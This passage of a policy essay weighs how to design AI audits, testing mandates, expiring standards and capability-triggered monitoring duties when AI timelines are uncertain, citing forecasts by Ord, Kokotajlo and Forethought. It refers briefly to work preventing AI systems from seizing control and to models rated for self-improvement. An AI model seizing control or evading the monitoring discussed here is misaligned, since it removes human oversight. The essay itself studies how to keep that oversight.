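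By contrast, Clark put compulsory third-party testing before a model's release among the measures that might make sense on very short timelines but that people could regret if AI took longer. He thought it would add friction and could provoke a political backlash, as California's SB 1047 had. Some of that friction would fall on his employer, so he is not a neutral judge, but his distinction is still useful. Building up a supply of good evaluators is a cheap investment on any timeline, and it also makes a later testing mandate less burdensome, because developers would not all be queuing for the same few auditors.

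Ord objects to planning around a single date. He points out that earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the best-known believers in short timelines, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but also a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. He roughly guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

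Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, so some of Ord's numbers are out of date. Ord's general argument still holds, because even a 65% chance before 2028 leaves a 35% chance of a later date, which is large enough to plan for.

Forethought's January 2026 note estimates on which AI timelines work would achieve most, as well as considering which are likely. It estimates that work to prevent AI systems from seizing control would achieve most on timelines of two to ten years. People who can already do this work have the most effect at the short end of that range, and funders at the long end, because organisations need time to spend large sums well. Other work to improve the future, such as preventing small groups from using AI to take power, would achieve most on timelines longer than ten years, according to the note.

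For compliance, that suggests an experienced model evaluator should probably work on this year's models, while a foundation with $50 million might pay to train auditors who qualify in 2030. Forethought's estimates are rough, though. Its two estimators thought a future without an AI takeover would be about 30% or 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, but they said that repeating the exercise on another day could easily reverse the ranking.

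### Starting early without fixing bad methods in place

The strongest reason to start now is that some of the steps take time no matter how much is spent on them. Committees have to reach agreement, and auditors need to do several audits to become experienced. Governments that wait until AI is plainly dangerous may have only crude options left, such as a temporary ban.

The objection to investing now is that early rules can lock in immature methods. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *The closing window for AI governance* that the AI Act and the AI Office "risk being premature" because they could commit institutions to a path that doesn't match how AI develops. It notes that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. But it also thinks time to shape AI governance is running out, and it recommends giving governments more technical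 staff and faster ways to adapt their rules.

Compute thresholds are a good example of an immature method. Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* that their growing imprecision contributed to the veto of SB 1047. A doubtful method can therefore weaken political support for a regime as well as make it less accurate.

The objection is much stronger for test methods than for institutions. A legal right for auditors to read internal records will be useful whatever kind of model a developer builds. So will a confidential channel for whistleblowers or a public body that rechecks audits. A list of 12 required tests could be obsolete within a year and still give legal protection to the companies that pass them. Governments can start building these institutions early and put the test methods in documents that are easy to replace.

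Institutions can lock in a mistake, as Gujarat did with how it paid auditors. Legislators should therefore decide how AI auditors will be paid before developers sign the first audit contracts, even if they leave the test methods for later.

An expiry date on a standard works best if developers lose only the legal protection they get from following the standard, while the underlying duty remains. Suppose a standard for testing cyberattack abilities lapses after 18 months. If the next edition is late, developers must still show that their models are acceptably safe, but they can no longer do so just by following the old tests. Companies with staff on the standards committee would then want the next edition finished on time. An expiry date for the whole law would instead encourage delay, because opponents could end the duty just by blocking the law's renewal.

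Scheduled reviews are less likely to leave a gap, but yearly ones may be too slow. The International AI Safety Report, a summary of the science for policymakers backed by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025. By October its leaders had decided that one report a year could not keep up, and they published an interim update. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a finding that the length of software tasks the best AI could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August. If METR's estimate is right, a yearly review of Anthropic's models now has to cover almost as much progress as a review every two years did before October 2025. Review boards should also be able to meet early after a surprising result.

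Another design ties a duty to what a model can do instead of to a date, so legislators don't have to choose a forecast. For example, a law could require continuous outside monitoring once AI can carry out most of a developer's research without people. The duty would start in 2027 if AI could do that by then, and if it took until 2040, companies would avoid 13 years of unnecessary cost. Companies already classify their own models by capability. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI put one of its newest models in its "High" category for AI self-improvement.

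The hard part is deciding when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. If a law had set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times would not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it, even after 11 weeks of unusually good access.

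A law could deal with this by starting the duty when a doubling becomes plausible and letting the developer end it by showing that the true figure is lower. The developer has the best data, so it should have to produce them. Legislators could also set a lower threshold that only gives evaluators access, so that they know the company's systems before stricter duties begin. Someone still has to train those evaluators in advance, because a duty triggered in 2027 will achieve little if they do not qualify until 2029.
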